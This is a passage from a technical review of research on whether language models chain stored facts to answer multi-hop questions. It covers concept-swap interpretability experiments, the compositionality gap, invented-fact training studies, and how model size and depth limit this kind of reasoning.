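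They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the bridge entity with a random one from the same category. A swap succeeded only if the answer that fit the new entity became the model's top answer. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The lens vector for "spider" might already contain a little of "8", since the two often go together. Swapping in "ant" would then bring some "6" with it, and the model would need no second hop. In that case, swapping "spider" for "ant" should take effect at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6" directly. The researchers applied both kinds of swap to different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the bridge entity ("spider" in this example) took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is good evidence that the model uses the bridge before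 it has computed the answer. However, the evidence comes from successful trials, and because the 17% is a median, swapping the bridge may still have swapped part of the answer directly in a few prompts.

Another test used a representation of the bridge built without the lens. For each of 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers collected other prompts that implied the same entity through different clues and asked different questions about it. They averaged the model's activity over these prompts and subtracted the average for all the entities. They then split the result into a combination of up to 25 lens vectors, which typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, and a remainder.

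Swapping the small lens part changed the answer in 61% of trials, about as often as swapping the lens vectors for the words themselves (60%). Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the lens part fixed so that later layers could not rebuild the concept there. When a model answers a two-hop question about China, for instance, it evidently relies mainly on the small part of its representation that would let it say "China".

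This result also suggests that the model stores associations between concepts. The researchers built each representation from other clues and questions, yet it still redirected the answer to a differently worded prompt. A link between particular words would be unlikely to transfer in this way.

The model's weights seem suited to passing such concepts on. In the middle layers, the next layer's feed-forward part responded roughly ten times as strongly to lens vectors as to random directions. It responded no more strongly to the outputs of individual units in the previous layer than to random directions. In the key-value account, many keys in later layers match the concepts that earlier layers produce, so one lookup's output can be the next one's input.

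The success rates do not measure how often models chain facts. A swap may fail because the model took a shortcut, because the lens vector poorly matched the model's representation of the entity, or because the swap was too weak to overcome the original answer.

### One concept, many questions

If later layers work on whatever concept they receive, one change to that concept should alter the answers to many different questions. The researchers tested this with prompts that named a country, such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and a prompt asking for France's continent. They made the same swap in each prompt, replacing the lens vector for "France" with the one for "China". The model gave China's capital, language and continent.

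They extended the test to months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 192 swaps in all. The new answer came first in 76 swaps (40%), and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps for countries succeeded, but none of those for number words did.

Failures occurred mostly where the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens. The researchers could not tell whether the model handles small numbers in some other way or whether its representations of them don't line up with the lens vectors for the number words. The experiment shows that many operations can share a representation of France, but not that every concept works this way.

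Chaining saves storage because different questions can share the same links. Suppose a model knows 1,000 descriptions that each pick out one of 100 countries, and 50 facts about each country. To answer every two-hop question by chaining, it needs 6,000 links: 1,000 from descriptions to countries and 5,000 from countries to facts. Storing each answer directly would take 50,000 links. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* similarly suggests that strengthening these two-step paths could help models use their parameters more efficiently. But this argument has the same difficulty as Hinton's argument from compression, because a small model has the most to gain from saving room.

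The same information can also affect a model's output without passing through the shared concept. In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude eight passages in various languages and swapped the name of each language for another. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" for a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still noticed when they inserted a French sentence. "Spanish" was in the lens readout every time, but it affected only the answers that required the model to identify the language and then use that fact.

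This fits the distinction between concept association and co-occurrence fairly well. To continue a Spanish passage, a model must have learned which words tend to follow which in Spanish, but it can learn that without using the concept of Spanish. Naming a Spanish author requires it to connect the passage with something the passage doesn't mention.

### Longer chains and the order of the layers

If each step builds on the last, the steps of a longer chain should occur in successively later layers. The researchers tested this on Opus 4.5 with the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires the model to find 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers rose together in the readouts at first, but they reached the top in the right order: 21 about 71% of the way through the model, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers.

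Activation patching confirmed the order. The researchers averaged the activity over prompts in which the first sum was not 21, subtracted the average for prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference at one layer at a time. This changed the answer only around 71% of the way through the layers. The corresponding edit for 42 worked at around 79%, and the one for 49 only in the last few layers.

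Putting the same number into two different steps in Sonnet 4.5 also led to different answers. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) the model's first choice, while replacing 42 with 63 made it 70 (63 + 7). This is strong evidence for chaining, because a number that merely pushed the model towards one particular answer would have done so in both places. The model also appeared to combine "times" and "2" into a single operation. Its readout contained "doubled", and swapping this for "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7).

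Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect on the answer. This suggests that the model did the first addition in a form that the lens does not detect.

Liu and colleagues got less orderly results when they examined chains of facts. They tested GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B on questions with two, three and four hops, and included only those for which a model answered both the full question and every single-fact question correctly. They read vectors with a method called Patchscopes, which gives the model a second prompt containing several examples of names with short descriptions. The vector is then inserted in place of the next name, and the model describes whatever the vector represents.

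If a model worked strictly hop by hop, the first bridge entity should become readable in an earlier layer than the final answer. This happened with two-hop questions in Llama 3, where the bridge was first readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the end of the subject's name, and the answer at layer 10.1, at the end of the question. With four-hop questions, the answer was first readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this reversal layer-order inversion.

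One proposed explanation is a second kind of recall, in which the words accumulated by the end of a question trigger the answer directly, even if the model has not identified the entities in between. For instance, a question that asks for a continent has few possible answers, so a model could have a good guess before working anything out.

To see whether these early guesses matter, Liu and colleagues put damaged vectors into intact runs. In GPT-J, damage to the early layers at the last few tokens of the question reduced the probability of the right answer more than damage at the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the stronger model, damage at the subject did much more harm. The direct route therefore seems to have contributed substantially to the weaker model's answers and much less to the stronger model's. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier study that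 supports the existence of such a route, in which models still answered certain multi-hop questions after researchers had removed their knowledge of the first fact.

The inversion is less clear in GPT-J than in Llama 3. In GPT-J's unfiltered averages for four-hop questions, which cover only 42 questions, the first bridge entity became readable at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5, which is the normal order. Patchscopes readings from early layers are also noisy and can contain an entity's name by accident. Liu and colleagues filtered the readings to reduce this, and the inversion in Llama 3 remained.

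These findings do little to undermine the two-hop results for Claude, since the inversion did not appear with two hops. But they weaken the idea that a model always resolves a long chain of facts one layer at a time. Arithmetic may be more orderly because the shortcut is less useful there. Training text probably contains little that links 4, 17, 2 and 7 with 49, whereas famous people, countries and languages often appear together. The lens may also have failed to show early guesses in Claude, because its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Layer 4 of Llama 3 8B is well within the first third.

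### Removing the concepts

Besides swapping concepts, the researchers tested what Sonnet 4.5 could do without them. At each position, across a range of middle layers, they removed the ten most active lens vectors. They kept the vector for any word among the model's ten most likely next words, because removing it would have stopped the model from giving an answer it had already reached.

The strongest version of this ablation, which covered the widest range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to almost zero. The model's predictions on ordinary text changed much less. When they did change, they often failed to reflect something the passage implied but did not state, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The continuation was still fluent but more generic.

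Across 14 tasks, the damage was uneven:

| Hardly affected by the strongest ablation | Fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions with free answers |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Two-hop questions |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Translation and summarising |
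| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

The model could no longer answer two-hop questions after the ablation removed the concepts in between, which agrees with the chaining claim. But it also did badly on trivia questions, many of which need only one fact, when it had to produce the answer itself, although it could still choose among given answers. The model seems to have lost a more general ability to recall information that the text doesn't supply.

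On mathematical word problems, the ablation hurt performance much more when the model answered directly than when it wrote out its steps. The researchers think the written steps made up for the missing concepts by recording the intermediate results.

### What the lens leaves out

The Jacobian lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so it can identify only concepts that fit into a single token, such as "spider". When the bridge entity was "photosynthesis", which takes more than one token, the lens detected only the fragment "phot". Reading and swapping the bridge entity both became less reliable as its name got longer. Some swaps may therefore have failed more because of the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, than because of how the model reasons.

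The researchers tried to get around this with a second method, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that stop just before the word would appear. They averaged the model's activity at the end of those passages and adjusted the average to bring out what was distinctive about the word. This method read "photosynthesis" correctly. They also used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, which changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Its success hardly depended on how many tokens a name had. However, like the tuned lens, it sometimes showed the answer instead of an intermediate step, so its readouts are a less reliable record of those steps.

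A readout is also only a list, so one that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show which of these the model has connected or how. The researchers acknowledge that the model may organise its concepts in ways the lens cannot detect.

The hypothesis is about associations, which are links between concepts. These experiments show concepts becoming active in a useful order, and the swaps show that each concept affects what follows. But the link from spiders to eight legs is in the weights, and the researchers didn't count such links or measure how much room they take up. They did estimate that about 25 lens vectors were meaningfully active at a time at a typical position in the middle layers. That is a limit on how much can be active in the model at once, and it doesn't measure how many facts the model has stored.

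Swaps worked more often on Sonnet 4.5 than on Haiku 4.5, but no more often on Opus 4.5 than on Sonnet 4.5. The experiment did not separate the effect of storage from the effects of depth or training. The researchers studied mainly large, fully trained models, and they do not know whether small models have an equally rich set of shared concepts, a less reliable one, or none.

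## Why a model can know both facts and still fail to combine them

Anthropic's swaps are good evidence that a model can chain two stored facts, but models often fail to do so. Many models can name the performer of "Imagine" and John Lennon's wife, but answer incorrectly when asked directly for the wife of the performer of "Imagine". These failures are a problem for the hypothesis that multi-step reasoning consists of following stored associations, because a model that has stored both associations should be able to follow them.

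### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those whose two single facts it knows:

gap = (both single facts right, two-hop answer wrong) / (both single facts right)

Suppose a small model knows both facts for 400 of 1,000 two-hop questions and answers 240 of those 400 correctly. Its gap, the share it gets wrong despite knowing both facts, is 160/400, or 40%. A larger model knows both facts for 800 of the questions and answers 480 of those correctly. It gives twice as many right answers because it knows more facts, but it is no better at combining them, since its gap is also 40% (320/800).

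Press and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they tested the GPT-3 models on celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. Larger models knew more single facts, but Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that the gap persisted up to 175 billion parameters.

Size has made more difference in newer models. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested several model families on four tasks, such as giving the birth year of a book's author. In Llama 3, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion. In OLMo 2, another open family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. The gains shrank as the models grew, and the gap in Llama 3 did not narrow between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

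The prompts contained ten example pairs, such as a book title and a year, followed by a new title. The model had to infer the task from the examples, so some of its errors may come from misreading the task. The gap also varied widely around the averages, ranging from 20% to 100% across 18 tasks in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.

### Right answers without a chain

A model with a low gap may still be reaching the right answers by a shortcut instead of chaining facts. Suppose a question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model could get this answer without working out the year, because Johansson's name appears near "United States" in many texts and the United States is a likely guess for any question about a country.

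In 2024, Yang and colleagues compared 41 models and tried to exclude such cases by dropping questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. The best models of the time combined the facts correctly for only about 8% of the remaining questions. They succeeded at least 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only about 6% of the time when it was a year.

A question with a country in the middle has as many steps as one with a year, so the number of steps alone can't easily explain the difference. Models may get more practice with countries, because writers often go from a country to its capital, currency or language, and much less often from a year to something that happened in it. This explanation is a guess. The questions behind the 8% figure may also be harder than the ones people usually ask, because dropping every question whose subject and answer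 appear together removes the best-known connections.

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge inside the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, using the logit lens on questions the model answered correctly. The English opposite showed up clearly in the middle layers when the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, but the director hardly ever appeared when it had to give the birth year of a film's director. In 82% of examples across all tasks, the trace of a bridge was either strong or almost absent, as if the model had two distinct ways of answering. Tasks with a stronger trace were only slightly more likely to have high accuracy.

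The arrangement of the model's word vectors did predict the method. For some tasks, adding the same fixed vector to any subject's vector gives a result close to the answer's vector. The better this worked for a task, the weaker the trace of the bridge (r² = 0.65). This resembles geometric memory, in which a model skips the intermediate steps because training has already arranged the start and end of the path. The logit lens can miss a bridge that is present, but a second reading method gave similar results. Answering directly therefore seems to be a normal way for models to handle two-hop questions.

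### Newer and larger models

The 8% figure is out of date. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built a test from facts that are unlikely to appear together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Always guessing the most common answer would score less than 5%.

GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-hop questions, they scored 3.9%, 7% and 34%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

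Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro achieved their scores with the help of filler tokens, the numbers from 1 to 300, which Greenblatt placed after the question. These numbers carry no information about the answer, but they give the model more positions at which to compute before it responds. Without them, Opus 4 answered 17% of the two-hop questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 46%.

Users cannot switch off the Gemini model's written reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround to make it answer immediately and marked any response containing visible reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning may still have been hidden, but Greenblatt puts the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%.

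Lack of knowledge explains few of the errors. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. When it had to answer immediately, it did worse than the older Opus 4. If Gemini 3 Pro knows the single facts about as well, its gap on this test is roughly 40%, which is probably far smaller than GPT-4's but still large. If stronger associations were easier to chain, scores should rise on better-known facts. On a subset of such facts, Opus 4's score rose to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell to 53%.

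Greenblatt also put the facts in the prompt, as tables that listed every possible answer to each step. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 followed two or three links perfectly and four links more than 75% of the time. This task requires only matching strings of text, but the result shows that the model can perform several dependent steps before it answers. It has trouble performing them on facts stored in its weights.

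Less capable models struggle to combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu gave models three people's birth years, followed by three statements that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of the other people. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, and most of the gain over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts. No other model in the comparison reliably beat guessing. Since the answer was in the prompt, storage could not have been the obstacle. Following a link from one fact to another appears to be a separate skill, and ordinary training develops it slowly.

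### Two invented facts

Developers rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to know whether a commercial model has seen two facts combined before. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by finetuning existing models on invented facts. In a typical pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question was "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

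They created 693 such sets and expressed each fact in 30 wordings. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written steps, so the models had plenty of practice combining facts. The other 243 sets appeared in training only as separate facts and served as the test.

All four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the single facts and usually answered the two-hop questions correctly when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance. The researchers could measure answer probabilities in two of the models, and in both the right city was hardly more probable than a random one, so those models were not getting closer to the answer.

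*Hopping Too Late* suggested that a chain may break because the model finds the bridge in a later layer than the one that stores the next fact. Balesni and colleagues point out that if training placed each fact in a random layer, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so accuracy should be around 50%. They then trained Llama 3 8B to store the marriages in roughly the first third of its 32 layers and the birthplaces in the next third, but it still failed to combine them. They also trained the model to represent "Hay" in a middle layer whenever it read "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for its training questions but not for new ones. The order in which the facts are stored therefore can't be the only obstacle to combining them.

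Accuracy rose above chance when the two facts appeared in the same training document. But the model may not have chained the facts, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can teach it to connect them directly.

The most informative result came from mixing invented facts with real ones. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language or when it was released. The model had learned about Scala in its original training, but no text could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, Martin Odersky, so shortcuts cannot explain its correct answers. Across 17 groups of such facts, the model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If it succeeded only on questions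 whose real fact it knew, it combined the two facts in only about three out of ten of those cases.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because the model learns the bridge entity in two different roles. It learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns about Russ's marriage, and to read "Hay" as an input when it learns about Hay's birthplace. To combine the facts, it must use its output form of Hay as an input, but nothing in its training has made the two forms compatible. (Wang and Sun proposed a similar split between representations to explain the reversal curse.) Writing out the steps solves the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact was enough to make the combination work.

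### A rule that arrives late

Small transformers trained from scratch give researchers more control, because they know every fact and combination in the training data. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) traces this line of work to Boshi Wang and colleagues, who found in 2024 that such models can learn to combine facts by grokking. In grokking, a model first memorises the training examples and then suddenly, late in training, begins to apply a rule that works on new ones.

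*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeats that set-up. The researchers created 2,000 entities and 40,000 single facts like "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", with meaningless symbols in place of the names. Of these facts, 5% were isolated facts, which appeared in training only on their own. The other 95%, called practised facts here, also appeared in 273,600 two-hop training examples.

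An eight-layer transformer soon memorised its training examples, but at first it could not answer two-hop questions it had not seen. Much later, its accuracy on new combinations of practised facts began to rise, eventually reaching 100%. Later still, it began to answer questions in which an isolated fact led to a practised one, but it never learned to answer those in which a practised fact led to an isolated one. If "Michelle was born in 1964" was an isolated fact, the model could not use it to say when Barack's wife was born, even though it gave the right year when asked about Michelle by name.

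The model had learned a general rule for combining facts, but the rule covered only facts the model had already used as the second step of some chain.

### A hundred thousand invented people

Karmim and colleagues found an even stricter limit with ordinary English sentences. They invented 100,000 people and gave each one six details, such as a birth city and an employer, plus a friend and an enemy. Each person had five differently worded biographies. Half the people also appeared in text that combined two facts, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". The other half never appeared in such text, even as someone else's friend or enemy, because their friends and enemies all came from their own half.

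When trained without any combined text, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly and about 1% of two-hop questions. The researchers tried nine additions to the training text, some in sentences and some in a database-like format. With the best mixture, two-hop accuracy rose to 76% for people who had appeared in combined text. For everyone else, it stayed at 1% to 2% in all nine cases. Their two-hop accuracy was zero even among questions where the model had answered both single-fact questions correctly.

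Naming the bridge in the combined text did not help on its own. Sentences such as "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" left accuracy at 2%, while omitting Delia's name raised it to 54%. This is probably because a model can predict "Ashford" from "Delia Crane" alone, and so doesn't learn to connect Marcus to Ashford.

The 76% accuracy on two-hop questions is weaker evidence of chaining than it seems. The combined text seems to have included the facts that these questions asked for, so the model could have stored "friend born in Ashford" as another detail about Marcus. After the same training, it could name people's friends and enemies only 60% of the time, so it must have answered some two-hop questions without being able to name the bridge. Three-hop accuracy never rose above 2%. Karmim and colleagues likewise conclude that the extra text taught the model associations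 about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

Model size made no difference in the range tested. Models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all answered about 1% of two-hop questions correctly for people who had never appeared in combined text. This comparison did not include the nine additions to the training text, so larger models might have made better use of them.

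### What the upper layers learn

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* attributes the pattern to what different layers learn to do. The researchers used the logit lens to find where their eight-layer model represents the bridge. By layer 5, the model had turned "Barack's wife" into a representation of Michelle, which the later layers used to reach the final answer.

They next tested whether the model represents Michelle the same way across different facts. In a question that reached Michelle through Barack, they replaced the layer-5 vector with one taken from a different fact that also leads to her, such as one naming her as the author of a book. Early in training, this swap usually made the answer wrong, so the model must have represented her differently in each context. The model began to answer correctly despite the swap at about the time it began to answer new two-hop questions. Vectors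 from isolated facts became interchangeable later, just as the model began to answer questions in which an isolated fact came first.

The model starts with a separate representation for each route to an entity and ends with one shared by all of them. Its ability to combine facts improves as the shared representation develops. This change resembles the formation of a concept, and the result supports the storage and chaining claims in a small model whose training data the researchers fully controlled.

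The division of labour between layers explains why isolated facts fail as the second step. When the model learns "Michelle was born in 1964" as an isolated fact, "Michelle" is in the input, so the lower layers can retrieve 1964 immediately and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. In a question about Barack's wife, the lower layers first have to find Michelle, so the upper layers have to look up her birth year. They have never learned it, because the lower layers always supplied it.

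One test of this was whether a single linear transformation could predict the model's last vector from its layer-5 vector. The prediction was almost perfect for single facts, so the upper layers were doing little more than re-encoding an answer already present at layer 5. It was much worse for two-hop questions, which is consistent with the upper layers doing a lookup of their own.

This may also explain the result that puzzled Balesni and colleagues. Llama 3 8B was trained on text that mentions Scala in many contexts, some of which must have required it to use facts about Scala without seeing the name immediately beforehand. Facts practised in this way can serve as the second step even when the first fact is new. If this is right, the model should fail to combine a real first fact with an invented second one.

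### Two repairs

If the model fails because its upper layers lack facts stored in the lower ones, it could use the lower layers twice. The researchers trained a version in which the top four layers had the same weights as the bottom four, so the representation of Michelle passes through layers that store her birth year. This model, called a looped transformer, worked well on the artificial facts, but the approach worked less well on a more modern design and on real facts from Wikidata, an online database. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each type of question.

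| First fact, then second fact | GPT-style, artificial | Llama-style, artificial | GPT-style, Wikidata | Llama-style, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised, practised | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Isolated, practised | 97 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Practised, isolated | 97 | 83 | 79 | 74 |
| Isolated, isolated | 84 | 54 | 66 | 62 |

Without the loop, the GPT-style model stayed near chance on both kinds of artificial question that end in an isolated fact. The loop also made the two forms of the bridge more similar, as the explanation predicts. In the ordinary model, the layer-5 vector for an entity reached through a first fact had a cosine similarity of about zero with the layer-1 vector for the same entity as an input. In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81.

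The looped model combined more facts than the original, even though it had half as many separate layers and therefore fewer weights for storing information.

Venuto and Venuto fixed a similar model by changing only the text. They added a meaningless placeholder to each single fact, so that a relation such as "was born in" took the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. They presented both practised and isolated facts this way, as well as in the usual format. Accuracy on two-hop questions made from isolated facts rose from near zero to 100%, again through grokking, although the model had never seen those facts combined.

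The repair depended on a connection between the two groups of facts. It failed when the researchers put only the isolated facts in the new format, and also when they removed the two-hop examples. When they put only some of the isolated facts in the new format, the model improved only partly. They suggest that the practised facts link the new format to the rule for combining facts, and that the model can then apply this rule to any other fact it has seen in that format.

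This goes against Karmim and colleagues' conclusion that a model must see an entity in combined text before it can reason about it. In Venuto and Venuto's experiment, presenting the separate facts in a suitable form was enough. However, their main experiment used only 200 entities and a rigid format in which every relation has a fixed position. English sentences have no fixed position for the second step, so the equivalent in ordinary text is unclear.

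### Are isolated facts associations at all?

These experiments are strong evidence against the hypothesis. The researchers confirmed that the models had stored both facts by asking for each one, so more storage could not have helped. Karmim and colleagues therefore argue that their negative result would hold at any model size, since additional parameters cannot make up for training that the model never received.

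A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the model stored the facts only as isolated links. On this view, a model that can give Michelle Obama's birth year but can't use it to answer a question about Barack Obama's wife has linked the year to a name rather than to the person. The hypothesis is about deeper associations, so the failure of shallow ones does not refute it.

The patching experiments give "deep" some meaning beyond "usable in a chain", which the reply needs because the hypothesis would otherwise be true by definition. They measure whether a model has one representation of an entity or several, and the looped model's measurements show whether the representation it produces matches the one it can use to look up facts. By these measures, the isolated facts were attached to the entity as a word in the input, and the model could not retrieve them from its representation of the entity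 as a concept.

The reply must also account for the models trained by Balesni and colleagues. These models learned each fact in 30 wordings and could use it in written reasoning, which a link between words usually doesn't allow. Knowing a fact in many wordings therefore does not guarantee that a model can use it in a chain of reasoning without writing out the steps. A defender would have to require more of a concept association than surviving rewording.

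Even if the reply succeeds, it does little to support the scale claim. Practice, a change of format or the reuse of layers turned isolated links into usable ones. Zhang, Li and Wu's Referencing text had a similar effect by making the model use each fact. None of these changes made the model larger. For size to matter, a larger model would have to form usable links from text that leaves a smaller model with isolated ones. Karmim and colleagues saw no sign of this between 124 and 774 million parameters.

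That range is narrow, however, and all the models trained from scratch on these artificial facts were small by current standards, some with only eight layers. Ordinary training text also differs from artificial facts in ways that could help a large model. For example, related facts often appear in the same document. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether this can replace explicit practice. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% suggests that something about how recent models are made has overcome part of the problem. Greenblatt's test cannot show what it was, because these models differ from GPT-4 in training and possibly also in size.

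## Whether storage capacity or depth limits reasoning

According to the hypothesis, larger models reason better because they can store more associations. But a larger model usually also has wider vectors and more layers, so a smaller one could fail because it lacks storage, width or depth. Some researchers have looked for the smallest model that can learn a given reasoning task. Others have increased either the number of layers or the number of parameters while keeping the other fixed.

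### The smallest sufficient model

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, asked how large a model must be to infer facts that its training data imply but do not state. For example, if the data state that A is B's father and B is C's father, the model should infer that A is C's grandfather. They trained models from scratch on a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that each link two entities by a relation. They then tested the models on facts missing from the training data. Each model was given the first entity and the relation, and had to choose the second entity from ten options.

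Their first graph, FB15K-237, is drawn from Freebase, a large database that Google released. It contains 310,116 facts about 14,505 entities, with 237 kinds of relation. The researchers tried writing the facts as English sentences, but the results were clearer when they replaced every entity and relation with a random number. This removed clues in the names, such as a surname shared by a father and son.

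Larger models always fitted the training facts better. After long training, however, error on the missing links fell and then rose as model size increased. The largest models could match the best smaller ones if training stopped at the right time, but with further training they fitted the known facts so closely that their inferences got worse. Wang and colleagues therefore judged each model by the lowest error it reached during training. They defined the optimal size as that of the smallest model whose lowest error was about as low as any model's.

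Model size limited reasoning only up to an optimal size, above which extra parameters brought no further benefit on the same graph. Longer training helped small models catch up until this optimal size stabilized.

To find out what determines the optimal model size, the researchers generated artificial graphs from logical rules. A rule might be that if X is a neighbour of Y, and Y is located in Z, then X is located in Z. The optimal size rose when they added facts, entities or kinds of relation, but hardly changed when they added rules. Most of the extra capacity therefore probably goes to the facts that the rules apply to, which supports the idea that larger models can reason about more things. Since the rules are the most abstract thing a model can learn from these graphs, the result gives less support to the idea that abstraction itself takes up much capacity.

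The experiment does not isolate storage, however, because the researchers made their models larger by adding both width and layers.

### What the entropy measures

Wang and colleagues summarised the complexity of a graph in one number, its graph search entropy:

H(G) = Nₑ × (log λ + Hʳ)

The formula multiplies the number of entities, Nₑ, by the sum of two terms, log λ and Hʳ. Both terms describe a walk from entity to entity along the links, with each step chosen to make the route as unpredictable as possible. The term log λ is the average uncertainty about which entity comes next, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of a table that records which entities are linked. Hʳ is the average uncertainty about which relation the next step will follow.

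Suppose a graph has 1,000 people, each linked to one friend and one employer, both among the 1,000. Each step is a choice between two people, which gives 1 bit, and between two relations, which gives another. Multiplying these 2 bits by the 1,000 people gives a graph search entropy of 2,000 bits.

In the artificial graphs, the optimal model size grew roughly in proportion to this entropy, by about 124 parameters for each additional bit, or about 0.008 bits per parameter. The fitted line explained 85% of the variation between graphs and came close to the optimal size for FB15K-237, which the researchers had not used to fit it.

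At this rate, a model with a billion parameters could reason over a graph with about 8 million bits of search entropy. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, the same model could store about 2 billion bits of facts. By these estimates, reasoning needs about 250 times as many parameters per bit as storage, but the two kinds of bit measure different things.

If the links in the graph of 1,000 people are random, identifying the person at the end of each link takes about 10 bits, so recording all 2,000 links takes about 20,000 bits. The search entropy is only 2,000 bits because the wanderer already has the graph and only chooses between two links at each step. Even that figure counts each choice twice, once for the person and once for the relation. At the two published rates, storing this graph would take about 10,000 parameters and reasoning over it about 248,000. That is a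 ratio of about 25, which would differ for another graph.

Wang and colleagues also proved that the optimal size grows in proportion to the entropy, but only under certain assumptions. One is that entities share no meaning, as when their names are random numbers. They expect models trained on ordinary language to need no more parameters than their law predicts, because similar entities can share information. The figure is therefore limited evidence about the hypothesis, which holds that large models share information in this way.

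### More hops, more layers

Wei and colleagues suggested that a task with more sequential steps might need more layers. Yao, Du and colleagues tested this in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), using chains of two, three and four stored facts. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on facts that linked 500 invented people through 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor". They also trained it on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" and then tested whether it could answer new ones directly.

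With 20,000 two-hop questions in its training data, the model answered 99.9% of new two-hop questions correctly. With 20,000 three-hop questions, it answered only 2.5% of new ones correctly, and it needed 200,000 to reach 94.6%. For four hops, its accuracy on new questions was only 6.3% with a million training questions, but 100% with two million. It can't have reached 100% by memorising the answers, since two million is an eighth of the possible four-hop questions.

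The amount of training data therefore had to grow exponentially with the number of hops. The main cause was the number of ways to combine relations, which rises from 400 for two hops to 160,000 for four. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four-hop chains. Teaching shorter chains first also reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from two million to 100,000. Larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 770 million parameters, also needed more data as the number of hops grew.

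Yao and colleagues then used activation patching to see how the model answered four-hop questions. They replaced a vector at the end of one question with the vector from another question that differed in only one person along the chain. Changing the first person mainly had an effect in the first layer, changing the second mainly in the second and third layers, and changing later people in still higher layers. The model was following the chain in order, from lower layers to higher ones.

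It had to do this after reading the whole question, because the name came last. Yao and colleagues used this fact to prove that the number of layers, L, must in the worst case satisfy

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

for a chain of k hops, where d is the model's width, H is the number of attention heads in each layer, and p is the number of bits used for each value. (Attention heads are the separate units that move information between positions.)

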